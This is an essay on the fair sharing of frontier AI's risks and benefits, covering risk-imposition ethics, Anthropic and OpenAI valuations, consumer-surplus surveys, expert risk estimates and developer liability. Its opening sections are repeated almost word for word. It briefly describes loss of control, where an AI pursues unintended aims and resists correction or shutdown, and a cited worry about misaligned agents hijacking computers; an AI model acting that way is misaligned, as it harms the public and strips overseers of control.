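# Fair distribution of AI risks and benefits between developers and the people exposed

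## What makes the sharing of a risk fair or unfair?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Their founders, investors and employees stand to grow very rich if the systems work as hoped, but a disaster would harm people who own no part of the companies and never agreed to the venture. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether, and on what terms, such arrangements can be fair with nuclear plants, polluting factories and road traffic, where some people also gain from an activity that endangers others.

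In this debate, an AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of people's power to run their own affairs. Two routes get most of the attention. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. In severe misuse, people use a system to do damage they lack the skill to do alone, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, and informed people's estimates range from far below one per cent to above one half. Much of the argument about fairness does not depend on an agreed probability, but some of it does.

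Engineers and economists usually measure the size of a risk by its expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A 1 per cent chance of losing 4,000 dollars is an expected loss of 40 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists this as one of five common senses of the word, and the standard one in many technical fields. The expected loss doesn't show who put whom in danger. Risks are always "taken, run, or imposed", as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), and it matters a great deal whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune. A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm. The exposed are everyone the harm would affect if it occurred, whether or not they also benefit from the activity.

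The timing of an assessment or payment also matters. It is ex ante if it comes before anyone knows whether the harm will happen, and ex post if it comes after the harm or takes the standpoint of the people who suffered it. The encyclopedia gives the example of driving a very heavy load across an unreinforced bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of falling. If the bridge holds, a judge who looked only at the result would have to approve the decision to cross, though hardly anyone else would. If it falls and kills the driver, citing the odds will not answer the family's complaint.

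Most writers accept that people have a claim against others endangering them, and that good enough reasons can override it. If nobody could impose a risk without consent, a single objector could stop all driving in a town and ordinary life would halt, as both the encyclopedia and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, point out. Forbidding only risks above a certain probability does not obviously solve the problem. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition which treats the theft of a pin as a violation of rights has no natural place to set that threshold. Writers disagree about which reasons are good enough to override the claim. Hansson's own rules, one proposal among several, depend on whether the people exposed gain from a whole system of risks.

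### Who decides, who gains, who is exposed

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) gives a three-step procedure for finding what might be wrong with a particular risk. The analyst first identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decisions about it. The analyst then examines how these roles combine, because one person can hold one, two or all three, and some combinations are suspect. The final step is a moral assessment of each individual's balance of risk and benefit, the overall distribution, people's rights, and power. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement, not replace, the usual estimates of probability and severity.

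A climber alone on a mountain decides to take the risk, gains from it and is exposed to it, and few people would see any unfairness there. Problems start when different people hold these three roles. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) examined the possible combinations of roles in financial software that processes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and then records the results on it. The operators of these services set the rules and collect the fees, while the users, whose money the software holds, bear most of the harm from a failure. Ishmaev and colleagues single out two combinations as ethically problematic. One is deciding and gaining without matching exposure, which encourages people to take risks that others will bear and leaves those others no way to stop them. The other is being exposed without gaining anything or having a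 say.

Of 129 projects in Ishmaev and colleagues' July 2025 snapshot, 86 per cent let the operators change the governing software immediately, leaving users no time to withdraw if they dislike the change. Very few of the 32 recorded incidents came from such changes, but Ishmaev and colleagues still rank the danger as a high priority because the loss would be large and users could do nothing about it. I think that is the right way to treat a danger with no track record, such as AI catastrophe.

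## What makes the sharing of a risk fair or unfair?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Their founders, investors and employees stand to grow very rich if the systems work as hoped, while a disaster would harm people who own nothing in the companies and never agreed to the risk. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether, and on what terms, such an arrangement can be fair in the cases of nuclear plants, polluting factories and road traffic, where some people gain from an activity that endangers others.

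In this debate, an AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of people's power to run their own affairs. The two most discussed routes are loss of control and severe misuse. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. In severe misuse, people use a system to do damage they lack the skill to do themselves, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, and informed people's estimates range from far below one per cent to above one half. Much, but not all, of the argument about fairness can proceed without an agreed probability.

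Engineers and economists usually measure the size of a risk by its expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A 1 per cent chance of losing 4,000 dollars is an expected loss of 40 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists expected loss as one of five common senses of the word "risk", and the standard one in many technical fields. It leaves out who put whom in danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) that risks are always "taken, run, or imposed". It matters a great deal whether people seeking a fortune risk their own lives or someone else's. A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm. The exposed are everyone the harm would affect if it happened, whether or not they also benefit from the activity.

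Fairness also depends on timing. An assessment or payment is ex ante if it comes before anyone knows whether the harm will happen, and ex post if it comes after the harm or takes the standpoint of the people who suffered it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a very heavy load crossing an unreinforced bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of falling. If the bridge holds, someone judging only by the result would have to approve the decision, which hardly anyone would do. If it falls and kills the driver, the driver's family have a complaint that citing the odds does not answer.

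If nobody could impose a risk on anyone else without consent, a single objector could stop all driving in a town and ordinary life would come to a halt, as both the encyclopedia and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make germs more dangerous, point out. Requiring consent only above some probability of harm does not obviously solve the problem. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition that treats stealing a pin as a violation of rights has no natural place to set such a threshold. Many writers therefore accept that people have a claim against others endangering them, but that good enough reasons can override it. They disagree about which reasons are good enough. Hansson's rules, one proposal among several, depend on whether the people exposed benefit from a whole system of risks.

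### Who decides, who gains, who is exposed

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, gives a procedure for identifying possible ethical problems with a particular risk. The analyst first identifies the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. One person can hold one, two or all three of these roles, and some combinations are suspect, so the analyst then examines how the roles combine. Finally, the analyst evaluates the risk morally, considering each individual's balance of risk and benefit, the overall distribution, people's rights, and power. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement the usual estimates of probability and severity.

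A person climbing a mountain alone decides to take the risk, gains from it and is exposed to the harm, and few people would call that unfair. Problems start when different people hold these roles. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examines the possible combinations in financial software that processes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and then records the results on it. The operators set the rules and collect the fees, while a failure harms mostly the users, whose money the software holds. Ishmaev and colleagues identify two combinations as ethically problematic. In the first, some people decide and gain without matching exposure, which encourages them to take risks that fall on others who cannot stop them. In the second, people are exposed to a risk without gaining from it or having a say in it.

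Ishmaev and colleagues report that in 86 per cent of 129 projects in a July 2025 snapshot, operators could change the governing software at once, leaving users no time to withdraw if they disliked the change. Few of the 32 incidents on record reflect this hazard, but the researchers still give it high priority because the loss would be large and users could do nothing about it. That seems the right way to treat dangers with no track record, including AI catastrophe.

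Many people fall somewhere between the climber and the victim who gains nothing from the risk. A user who saves a small fee but leaves a large sum under an operator's control does technically benefit. Ishmaev and colleagues note that the gain is so small compared with the possible loss that the user is close to being exposed for no benefit. The same is true of someone who gets a handy chatbot but is also exposed to a catastrophic risk.

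People exposed to a risk have a separate complaint if they had no say in it. *Dominating Risk Impositions* gives the example of companies testing driverless cars on public streets. State officials and the companies decide on the tests between themselves, and no law requires them to consult the residents who might be hit. Residents would still have this complaint even if the cars were proven to make the streets safer on balance.

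An earlier version of the method, by Hansson and Hélène Hermansson, consists of seven questions. How far do the people exposed to a risk benefit from it? Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? If not, could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? How far do the exposed people decide whether to take the risk? Do they have the relevant information? Are there some, such as future generations, whom nobody can inform or include? Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies these questions to nuclear power. One of its cases is Indonesia, which has never run a commercial nuclear plant and is considering an untried reactor design from a company based in Singapore. Indonesia can refuse the reactor, but a country with no AI industry has no comparable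 way to refuse the risk of an AI catastrophe that starts elsewhere.

Developers only partly fit the suspect combination. They decide and they gain, but a loss of control bad enough to kill most people would probably kill them as well. Their exposure is still not in proportion to their gain. A founder and a farmer who has never used AI might face the same chance of death, but only the founder has a fortune to gain. Experts also expect the harm to fall unevenly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 of them rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor to 24 AI risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and the affected public got median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, while the companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2. These ratings are opinions, and they cover many harms well short of catastrophe.

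### Compensation in theory and compensation in fact

Much policy analysis relies on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A project that brings group A a gain of 100 and imposes an expected loss of 40 on group B passes, because A could give B 40 and keep 60.

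The payment need only be possible, according to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor wrote that whether the landowners should get anything was "a political question", on which economists could hardly give an opinion as economists. So the project passes even if A pays nothing and B ends up 40 worse off. A Pareto improvement leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the project would be one only if A actually paid B at least 40.

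| A pays B | A's net gain | B's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 41 | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The Kaldor-Hicks test considers only the total, which is 60 in every row. Its defenders see this as a sensible division of labour in which economists determine whether a project increases the total and elected politicians decide how to distribute it through taxes and transfers. In *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, Wight (2017) accepts the test only where a society already has basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability. This condition is demanding for AI, since many of the people exposed to its risks live in countries whose governments cannot tax those who gain.

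Without payment, B's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. A would go ahead just as readily if the loss were 140 and the project destroyed more value than it created. A duty to pay compensates B fully and gives A a reason to find out how large B's loss is.

The test can also contradict itself. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can rank a new situation above the old one and also the old one above the new. This can happen only when a change alters relative prices, which cost-benefit studies normally assume stay fixed. That assumption is harmless for a road bypass, but it looks doubtful for a technology that might change what most human work is worth.

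If the 40 stands for a 1 per cent chance of losing 4,000, an ex ante payment of 40 covers B's loss on average, but B is still down 3,960 if the loss happens. A could instead promise to pay 4,000 ex post, at the same expected cost, but that promise is worth something only if A can still pay and B is still there to collect. Expected values also leave out how much people mind disasters. *Efficient or Fair?*, a study of flood protection on the Rhine, notes that societies worry more about rare, catastrophic floods than about frequent mild ones.

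### Total gain, individual gain and fair division

Someone who says that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks might mean that the total gain exceeds the total loss, that each person can expect to gain, or that the gains are fairly divided. People often shift from one claim to another, but evidence for one may not support the other.

*Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom, 2018) discusses a case from the philosopher James Lenman in which the policy that saves the most lives leaves some people worse off. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 of them will die. For the same money, a government can halve everyone's risk, which brings the expected deaths down to 20. Or it can cut the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million and raise that of the remaining million to 1 in 100,000, which brings the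 expected deaths down to 11. The unequal policy saves nine more lives by making a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, so their expected loss exceeds their expected gain.

Hansson objects that weighing totals treats people as mere carriers of gains and losses. The talk on the myths of risk gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the damage to health. The neighbours bear the entire health risk but get a much smaller share of the money. Hansson adds that economists who would never approve of taking a rich person's money without consent coexist with risk analysts who let the rich endanger the poor whenever the gains are large enough. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, since the Kaldor-Hicks test comes from economics and also adds up gains and losses across people. But Hansson's demand is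 still clear. Justifying a risk to Ms Smith requires reasons why she in particular may be exposed to it, and a large national total is not in itself such a reason.

Even when everyone gains, people may disagree about how to split the gains. In the table, a payment of 41 leaves A with 59 and B with 1. Both are better off than if the project had never happened, but B, who carried all the danger, may still think the split absurd. These figures alone don't determine what a fair split would be. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom defend a view on which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, adjusted for what people have chosen. The adjustment comes from Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished the luck of a gamble that somebody accepted and could have declined from luck that simply befalls people. An investor who loses money on an AI company accepted that gamble, but most of the people a catastrophe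 would strike never accepted one.

Equal shares are not enough either, at least for dangers. Hayenhjelm (2012), in *What is a fair distribution of risk?*, points out that people want more of a good but less of a risk, that they want both divided fairly, and that reducing a risk can conflict with dividing it fairly. For example, a danger can be equalised by spreading it to people who were safe. Hayenhjelm proposes first asking whether an activity's level of risk and the spread of that risk can be justified at all, and only then evening out what remains through consent, precaution and compensation. The order matters in the example of A and B too, because if B's expected loss were 140, B would still be 40 short after A handed over the entire gain of 100.

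## Who gains from frontier AI, and who is exposed to its dangers?

The example of A and B assumed a gain of 100 and an expected loss of 40. Nobody has such precise figures for frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. Share prices indicate the value of the owners' stakes and surveys give a rough idea of what users gain, but estimates of the losses rest almost entirely on expert opinion.

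### The owners

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record 81.3 billion dollars from 980 million shares at 83 dollars each. The banks handling the sale then bought millions more, which brought the total to about 93.5 billion, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Press valuations of the whole company differ by hundreds of billions. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives about 1.5 trillion dollars at the offer price, on a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but don't yet hold. Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure of 1.1 trillion, at 85 dollars a share, appears to leave those out.

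Amazon and Google have the largest gains, with stakes worth about 316 billion dollars together. The seven founders hold roughly 20 billion each, or 142 billion in all, and each also sold about 280 million dollars' worth of shares in the offering. They own a minority of the company but control 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they are among both the main beneficiaries and the main decision-makers. Thousands of employees became rich too. Much of this wealth is new, as investors valued the whole company at 61.5 billion dollars in March 2025.

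Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares, but those sold in November amount to only about 6 per cent of the company on a fully diluted basis.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has no public share price and plans to list in 2027. In early November it reportedly took in the first 11 billion dollars of a funding round that values it at 1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Its revenue was running at about 50 billion dollars a year, and it had committed to buy more than 665 billion dollars' worth of chips and data-centre capacity, according to a report in July. Its owners could therefore lose a great deal of money even without a catastrophe.

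Nvidia's gains are more certain. It designs most of the chips that run AI models, and in the three months to 25 October 2026 it reported net income of 65.3 billion dollars on revenue of 115.8 billion, or about 56 cents of profit on every dollar of sales. In the same quarter it returned 28.1 billion dollars to shareholders, who keep that money whatever happens to AI later.

All five of these companies are American. Their shareholders can live anywhere, but the head offices, the founders and much of the tax revenue are in the United States. The United States also has the largest share of computing capacity, followed by China, and most countries have very little.

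### What the owners have promised to give away

Anthropic and its staff have made unusually large charitable commitments. Canelakes divides them into three channels, partly using estimates from the news site TechCrunch. All three consist of shares, so their value rises and falls with the share price.

| Channel | Value in dollars | Share price used | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic owns | 74 billion | 87.64 | No timetable yet |
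| Employees' pledged shares, plus the company's match | 23 billion + 53 billion | 95 | After a sales ban of up to 180 days for most holders |
| Founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | 112 billion | 83 | After a sales ban of up to 365 days, with part eligible at about 180 |

The fund received 5 per cent of the company, and the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. The company gives three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. The founders' pledge is the largest and the least secure. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

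This money could do a lot of good for people who are exposed to AI risk and own nothing. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that nonprofits working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope to receive some of it. But the people exposed to AI risk have no claim to it. The donors decide who gets it, and they could choose a university or an animal shelter without wronging anyone who was counting on the money. Proposals for a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets for the public, would give people a claim.

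### Are the gains really private?

Critics of AI companies often say that the gains are privatised and the risks socialised. The main reason to doubt that the gains are privatised is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business outside farming have captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value their innovations created since the Second World War. The rest went to other people, mostly as lower prices.

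NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises how Nordhaus reached his estimate. The estimate depends on the share of an invention's value that innovators keep in the first year (7 per cent) and the rate at which their extra profits then shrink (20 per cent a year). Profits shrink because patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products replace it. If an invention is worth 100 a year to society, the inventor collects 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than 1 a year after ten years, while society still receives 100 a year.

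The figure covers only profits above the normal return on capital, so it understates the total income that owners receive. It is also an average, and the share that producers keep varies widely. Those with well-defined products and strong patents, such as drug companies, can keep a large fraction of the value, while the value of better weather forecasting goes almost entirely to the public.

Nordhaus applied the estimate to the technology stocks of the late 1990s, which had risen in value by about 6 trillion dollars. That rise made sense if the new companies could keep 90 per cent of the value they created. If they kept the usual share, it should have been about 400 billion dollars. Nordhaus suspected that investors had overestimated how much the companies could keep.

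AI valuations raise the same doubt. Anthropic is valued at 1.1 trillion dollars and OpenAI at 1.25 trillion, or 2.35 trillion together. Investors may be repeating the mistake of the 1990s, or they may expect AI companies to keep a far larger share of the value they create than innovators usually do. They may also expect the total value to be enormous. If 2.35 trillion were 2.2 per cent of it, the total would be about 107 trillion dollars. I don't think anyone can yet tell which explanation is right, and the first two have opposite implications for how much of the gains stay private.

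Profit margins like Nvidia's suggest that at least one company in the chain is capturing much more than 2 per cent of the value. The economist Gregory Daco told *Fortune* (2026) that technological advances tend to produce "a winner-takes-all type of environment", at least at first, with large integrated firms collecting the early gains. The Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu argues in another *Fortune* article (2026) that the biggest AI companies are "extractive", with concentrated ownership and a business built on taking data and attention from everyone else.

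### What users gain

Direct estimates for AI are consistent with Nordhaus's finding. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay, by asking Americans whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. Each person was offered one amount, drawn at random from seven between 1 and 500 dollars. The researchers fitted a demand curve to the share who refused each amount, and the area under it gives the average value per user.

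In March 2026 the average value per user was 124.50 dollars a month, or 172 billion dollars a year across 115 million adult users. A later survey put the total at 183 billion in July 2026, up from 116 billion a year earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. Most of the growth since March came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the 172 billion dollars with worldwide consumer revenue from these tools of about 14 billion dollars in 2025, and conclude that consumers capture most of the gain. Collis earlier estimated that consumers received about 93 per cent of the gain in 2024, based on 97 billion dollars of consumer surplus and about 7 billion of US revenue.

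I think these percentages are too favourable to the companies. The 14 billion excludes sales to businesses, and OpenAI's total revenue alone is now more than three times that. Investors are also paying for future profits, which current revenue doesn't measure. To earn 7 per cent a year on 2.35 trillion dollars, the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI would need profits of about 165 billion a year, close to the entire current surplus of American users. This rough comparison is unfavourable to the companies, because it sets profits expected from the whole world against today's gains in one country, and users' gains will probably grow too. Users still gain a lot, so the claim that all the benefits go to shareholders is false.

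The surplus is uneven, though. The median was only 11.40 dollars a month in March 2026, so half of users would have given up every chatbot for less than about 137 dollars a year. The average is eleven times higher because a minority value the tools very highly, and 12 per cent refused even 500 dollars. People who don't use the tools have no surplus in this calculation, and they made up 44 per cent of working-age American adults in late 2025.

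Surveys of this kind can be inaccurate because people answer a hypothetical question, and those who join online panels may be keener on technology than average. The estimates may also be too low, partly because the calculation caps valuations at 500 dollars and because losing AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad as losing it for a month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out harms to third parties. A shift of income from wages to profits wouldn't appear in the 183 billion either, so a person can gain as a user while losing as a worker. Daco warned that labour's share of income could keep falling as long as gains stay concentrated in capital and a few firms, but attributed recent productivity growth to older automation, cost-cutting and investment, not AI. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) gives the opposing case, that investment made the higher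 incomes possible and workers are better off with a smaller share of a much bigger total.

### Who would lose in a catastrophe

People often use "catastrophe" for three different outcomes. Owners fare differently in each, so whether they share the risk depends on which outcome someone has in mind.

If AI led to human extinction, everyone alive would die, including the founders and shareholders. This is the only one of the three in which the loss is close to equal, though a child would lose more years of life than a pensioner, and people who would have been born later would lose the chance to live, if that counts as a loss to them. The gains beforehand would also be unequal, as with the founder and the farmer.

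A disaster that civilisation survived, such as an engineered pandemic or a long failure of power grids, would spread losses much less evenly than one it did not survive. Wealthy people can usually leave a dangerous city or pay for private care, and countries with weak hospitals would probably lose more people to the same pathogen. Owners of AI companies would lose money too, since their fortunes are mostly in shares, but a founder who lost nine-tenths of 20 billion dollars would still have 2 billion.

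The poor are not always harmed most. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the information, finance and national security sectors as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave agriculture and hospitality low ratings. An attack on banks and networks might do the most damage in rich countries that depend on them, while a farming village might be barely affected until fuel and medicine stopped arriving.

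Severe economic upheaval differs from the other two because it could make the owners richer. If AI systems did most paid work more cheaply than people, profits would rise as wages collapsed, and the losers would be people who live by their labour and own no shares. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and governments need taxpayers, and some researchers think this leverage forces the powerful to take other people into account. Replacing human labour with AI would also weaken that leverage, and people could suffer a lasting loss of control over their own affairs, which counts here as a catastrophe.

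Smaller costs of this kind already fall on people outside the companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes an electricity company in Ohio that told households to expect a 27-dollar increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. It also discusses writers who sued Anthropic for training on their books without permission. The court held that the training itself was lawful. The paper classes catastrophic risk as an externality alongside these costs, though people are less likely to notice a small chance of dying than a higher electricity bill.

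### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, already mentioned for its ratings of vulnerability, also estimates how likely such outcomes are. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

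The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes. Their highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. They gave the concentration of power and wealth in a few hands 18 per cent. With precautions, they lowered every estimate, but the first two risks and environmental harm were still at 12 per cent. Concentrated power was at 11 per cent, as was inequality with unemployment. No risk fell below 5 per cent. These figures cannot be added up, because many of the disasters overlap or would happen together.

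They also need careful reading because the study's definition of "catastrophic" covers much more than mass death. It includes any event that kills more than a million people or causes more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, as well as civilisation-wide harm, such as damage to democracy. A loss of 100 billion dollars is less than a tenth of Anthropic's market value. Someone who gave 12 per cent to a catastrophe from cyberattacks may have been thinking of large financial losses to banks. Estimates from forecasting tournaments that counted only far deadlier events, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

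The choice of experts probably raises the estimates as well. They specialize in AI risk, some of them volunteered for the study, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. About four-fifths came from Europe or North America, so the study is weak evidence of how people elsewhere see a risk they share. I read it as evidence that many informed people consider disasters on this scale a real possibility within five years, but I would put little weight on the exact percentages.

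The findings on responsibility do not depend on those percentages. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on how far each should deal with a risk, can deal with it, and contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The affected public scored 2 or 3. One expert wrote that the public lack "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the danger, and that holding them responsible would misplace the blame. The experts rated developers as moderately vulnerable, at 3 or 4, mostly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, whereas users and the public would suffer the harm itself.

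The researchers point out that it is normal for the people exposed to a danger to be separate from those responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers die in a crash, for example, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Aviation connects the two groups through binding standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or missing for AI. The researchers expect this gap to weaken AI companies' reasons for caution.

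The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to suppliers of computing power and data, whom they had also rated the least vulnerable. Amazon and Google are among the largest such suppliers and the biggest winners from Anthropic's listing, although Google also develops frontier models. A company that only sells computing power can gain a great deal from AI while being fairly safe from its harms and, in these experts' view, not mainly responsible for preventing them.

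### People who are exposed and gain little

People can be exposed to a catastrophe from AI without using it. A pandemic designed with a model's help would infect people who have never heard of the model. The direct gains, by contrast, go to people who own shares, use the tools a lot or work for the companies. A very large group is exposed to the risks but gains little or nothing directly. It includes the 44 per cent of working-age Americans who didn't use the tools in late 2025 and the many users who value a year of chatbots at less than 137 dollars. It also includes most people in countries where few own American shares and internet connections are poor. The surveys of consumer surplus cover only the United States, so they don't measure what users elsewhere gain.

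Nordhaus's finding is the best reason to think this group will eventually gain something. Most people benefit from electricity and antibiotics without having owned shares in the companies that developed them, and AI could likewise bring them cheaper goods and better medicine. But those gains come through prices, clinics and schools, and can take decades to reach poor places, while exposure begins as soon as a dangerous system exists. A 70-year-old who has never used a chatbot is at risk from a misused model today and may not live to receive any treatment AI makes possible.

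## Do developers take more risk when others share the losses?

A developer decides how much testing to do, how long to wait before a release and whether to build a system at all. If its owners collect the profits while other people bear most of the damage, the owners do best by taking more risk than the public would choose. How much more depends on how much of the damage the law can make the company pay for, and on what its rivals are doing.

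### Losses that stop at the company's assets

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested in it. Someone who bought $1,000 of Anthropic shares can lose all of that money, but the victims of an accident can't normally claim the shareholder's house. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on who should answer for the acts of AI agents, notes that some legal doctrines do make owners personally liable, and that people commonly see limited liability as a subsidy to entrepreneurship that benefits society. Few people would put their savings into a risky company if one bad decision by managers they had never met could bankrupt them.

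Victims pay for this subsidy when the damage exceeds what the company can cover. A company with 10 billion dollars that causes 5 billion dollars of damage can compensate everyone. If it causes 50 billion, the victims recover at most 10 billion and bear the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such companies, which lawyers call judgment-proof, take too little care. Once damages pass the value of the company, further harm costs the owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to make a 200-billion-dollar disaster half as large.

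The same paper examines whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof if courts found them liable for about 20 billion dollars, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic could pay that much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the document the company filed before selling shares that it had 131 billion dollars on hand. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

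Anthropic's market value of more than a trillion dollars would not help the victims much, because investors would sell their shares after such a disaster, and the money shareholders lost would not go to the people harmed. Insurance may not be enough either, since Anthropic warns investors that the entire industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Under present law, the victims of a very large disaster would therefore bear most of the cost.

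### Where the developer and society break even

Suppose a new AI system would be worth $10 trillion to society if it worked, and the developer would keep 5 per cent of this, or $0.5 trillion. A catastrophe would cost $200 trillion, of which the developer could lose at most $1 trillion. These figures are invented, but $1 trillion is close to Anthropic's market value, and 5 per cent is more than twice the average share of an innovation's value that Nordhaus estimated innovators keep.

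Someone who cares only about expected value breaks even when the chance of success times the gain equals the chance of catastrophe times the loss. The break-even probability of catastrophe is therefore the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Whose gains and losses | Gain from success (trillions) | Loss from catastrophe (trillions) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
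| Developer, losing at most 1 trillion | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Developer, liable for the full loss | 0.5 | 200 | 0.25% |
| Developer, liable for 5% of the loss | 0.5 | 10 | 4.8% |

At a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, society expects to lose 11 trillion dollars, but the developer expects to gain 0.35 trillion and goes ahead. Making the developer pay for all the losses produces the opposite mistake. At a 1 per cent chance, society would expect to gain 7.9 trillion, but a fully liable developer would expect to lose about 1.5 trillion and would abandon the project, because it would bear all of the losses and keep only a twentieth of the gains.

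Full liability does much better at encouraging precautions. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent and is worth 2.1 trillion dollars to society. A fully liable developer would pay about 2 trillion for it, but a developer that can lose only 1 trillion would pay no more than 15 billion. The second developer would therefore reject many measures that were worth far more to society than they cost.

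The last row of the table shows the liability that would lead a developer to make the right decision about whether to go ahead. A developer that keeps 5 per cent of the gains should bear 5 per cent of the losses, which here is 10 trillion dollars. No AI company is worth anything like that much. Some limit on liability therefore makes sense for inventors who create far more value than they keep, but the present limit is much too low for a danger of this size.

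The 4.8 per cent figure, like the Kaldor-Hicks test, is based only on totals, but how much risk society should accept depends partly on what each exposed person stands to gain. The calculation also assigns deaths a dollar value and assumes that a company cares only about money.

### Competition and delay

Companies lose money when their products hurt customers, even without a lawsuit, because people stop buying. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, explain why this pressure to make products safe is weak for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is, and a failure can harm people who never bought it. The paper compares this with a possible brake fault that led to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens and put pedestrians and other drivers in danger as well as the owners. Most victims of an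 AI catastrophe would also be people who hadn't bought the product.

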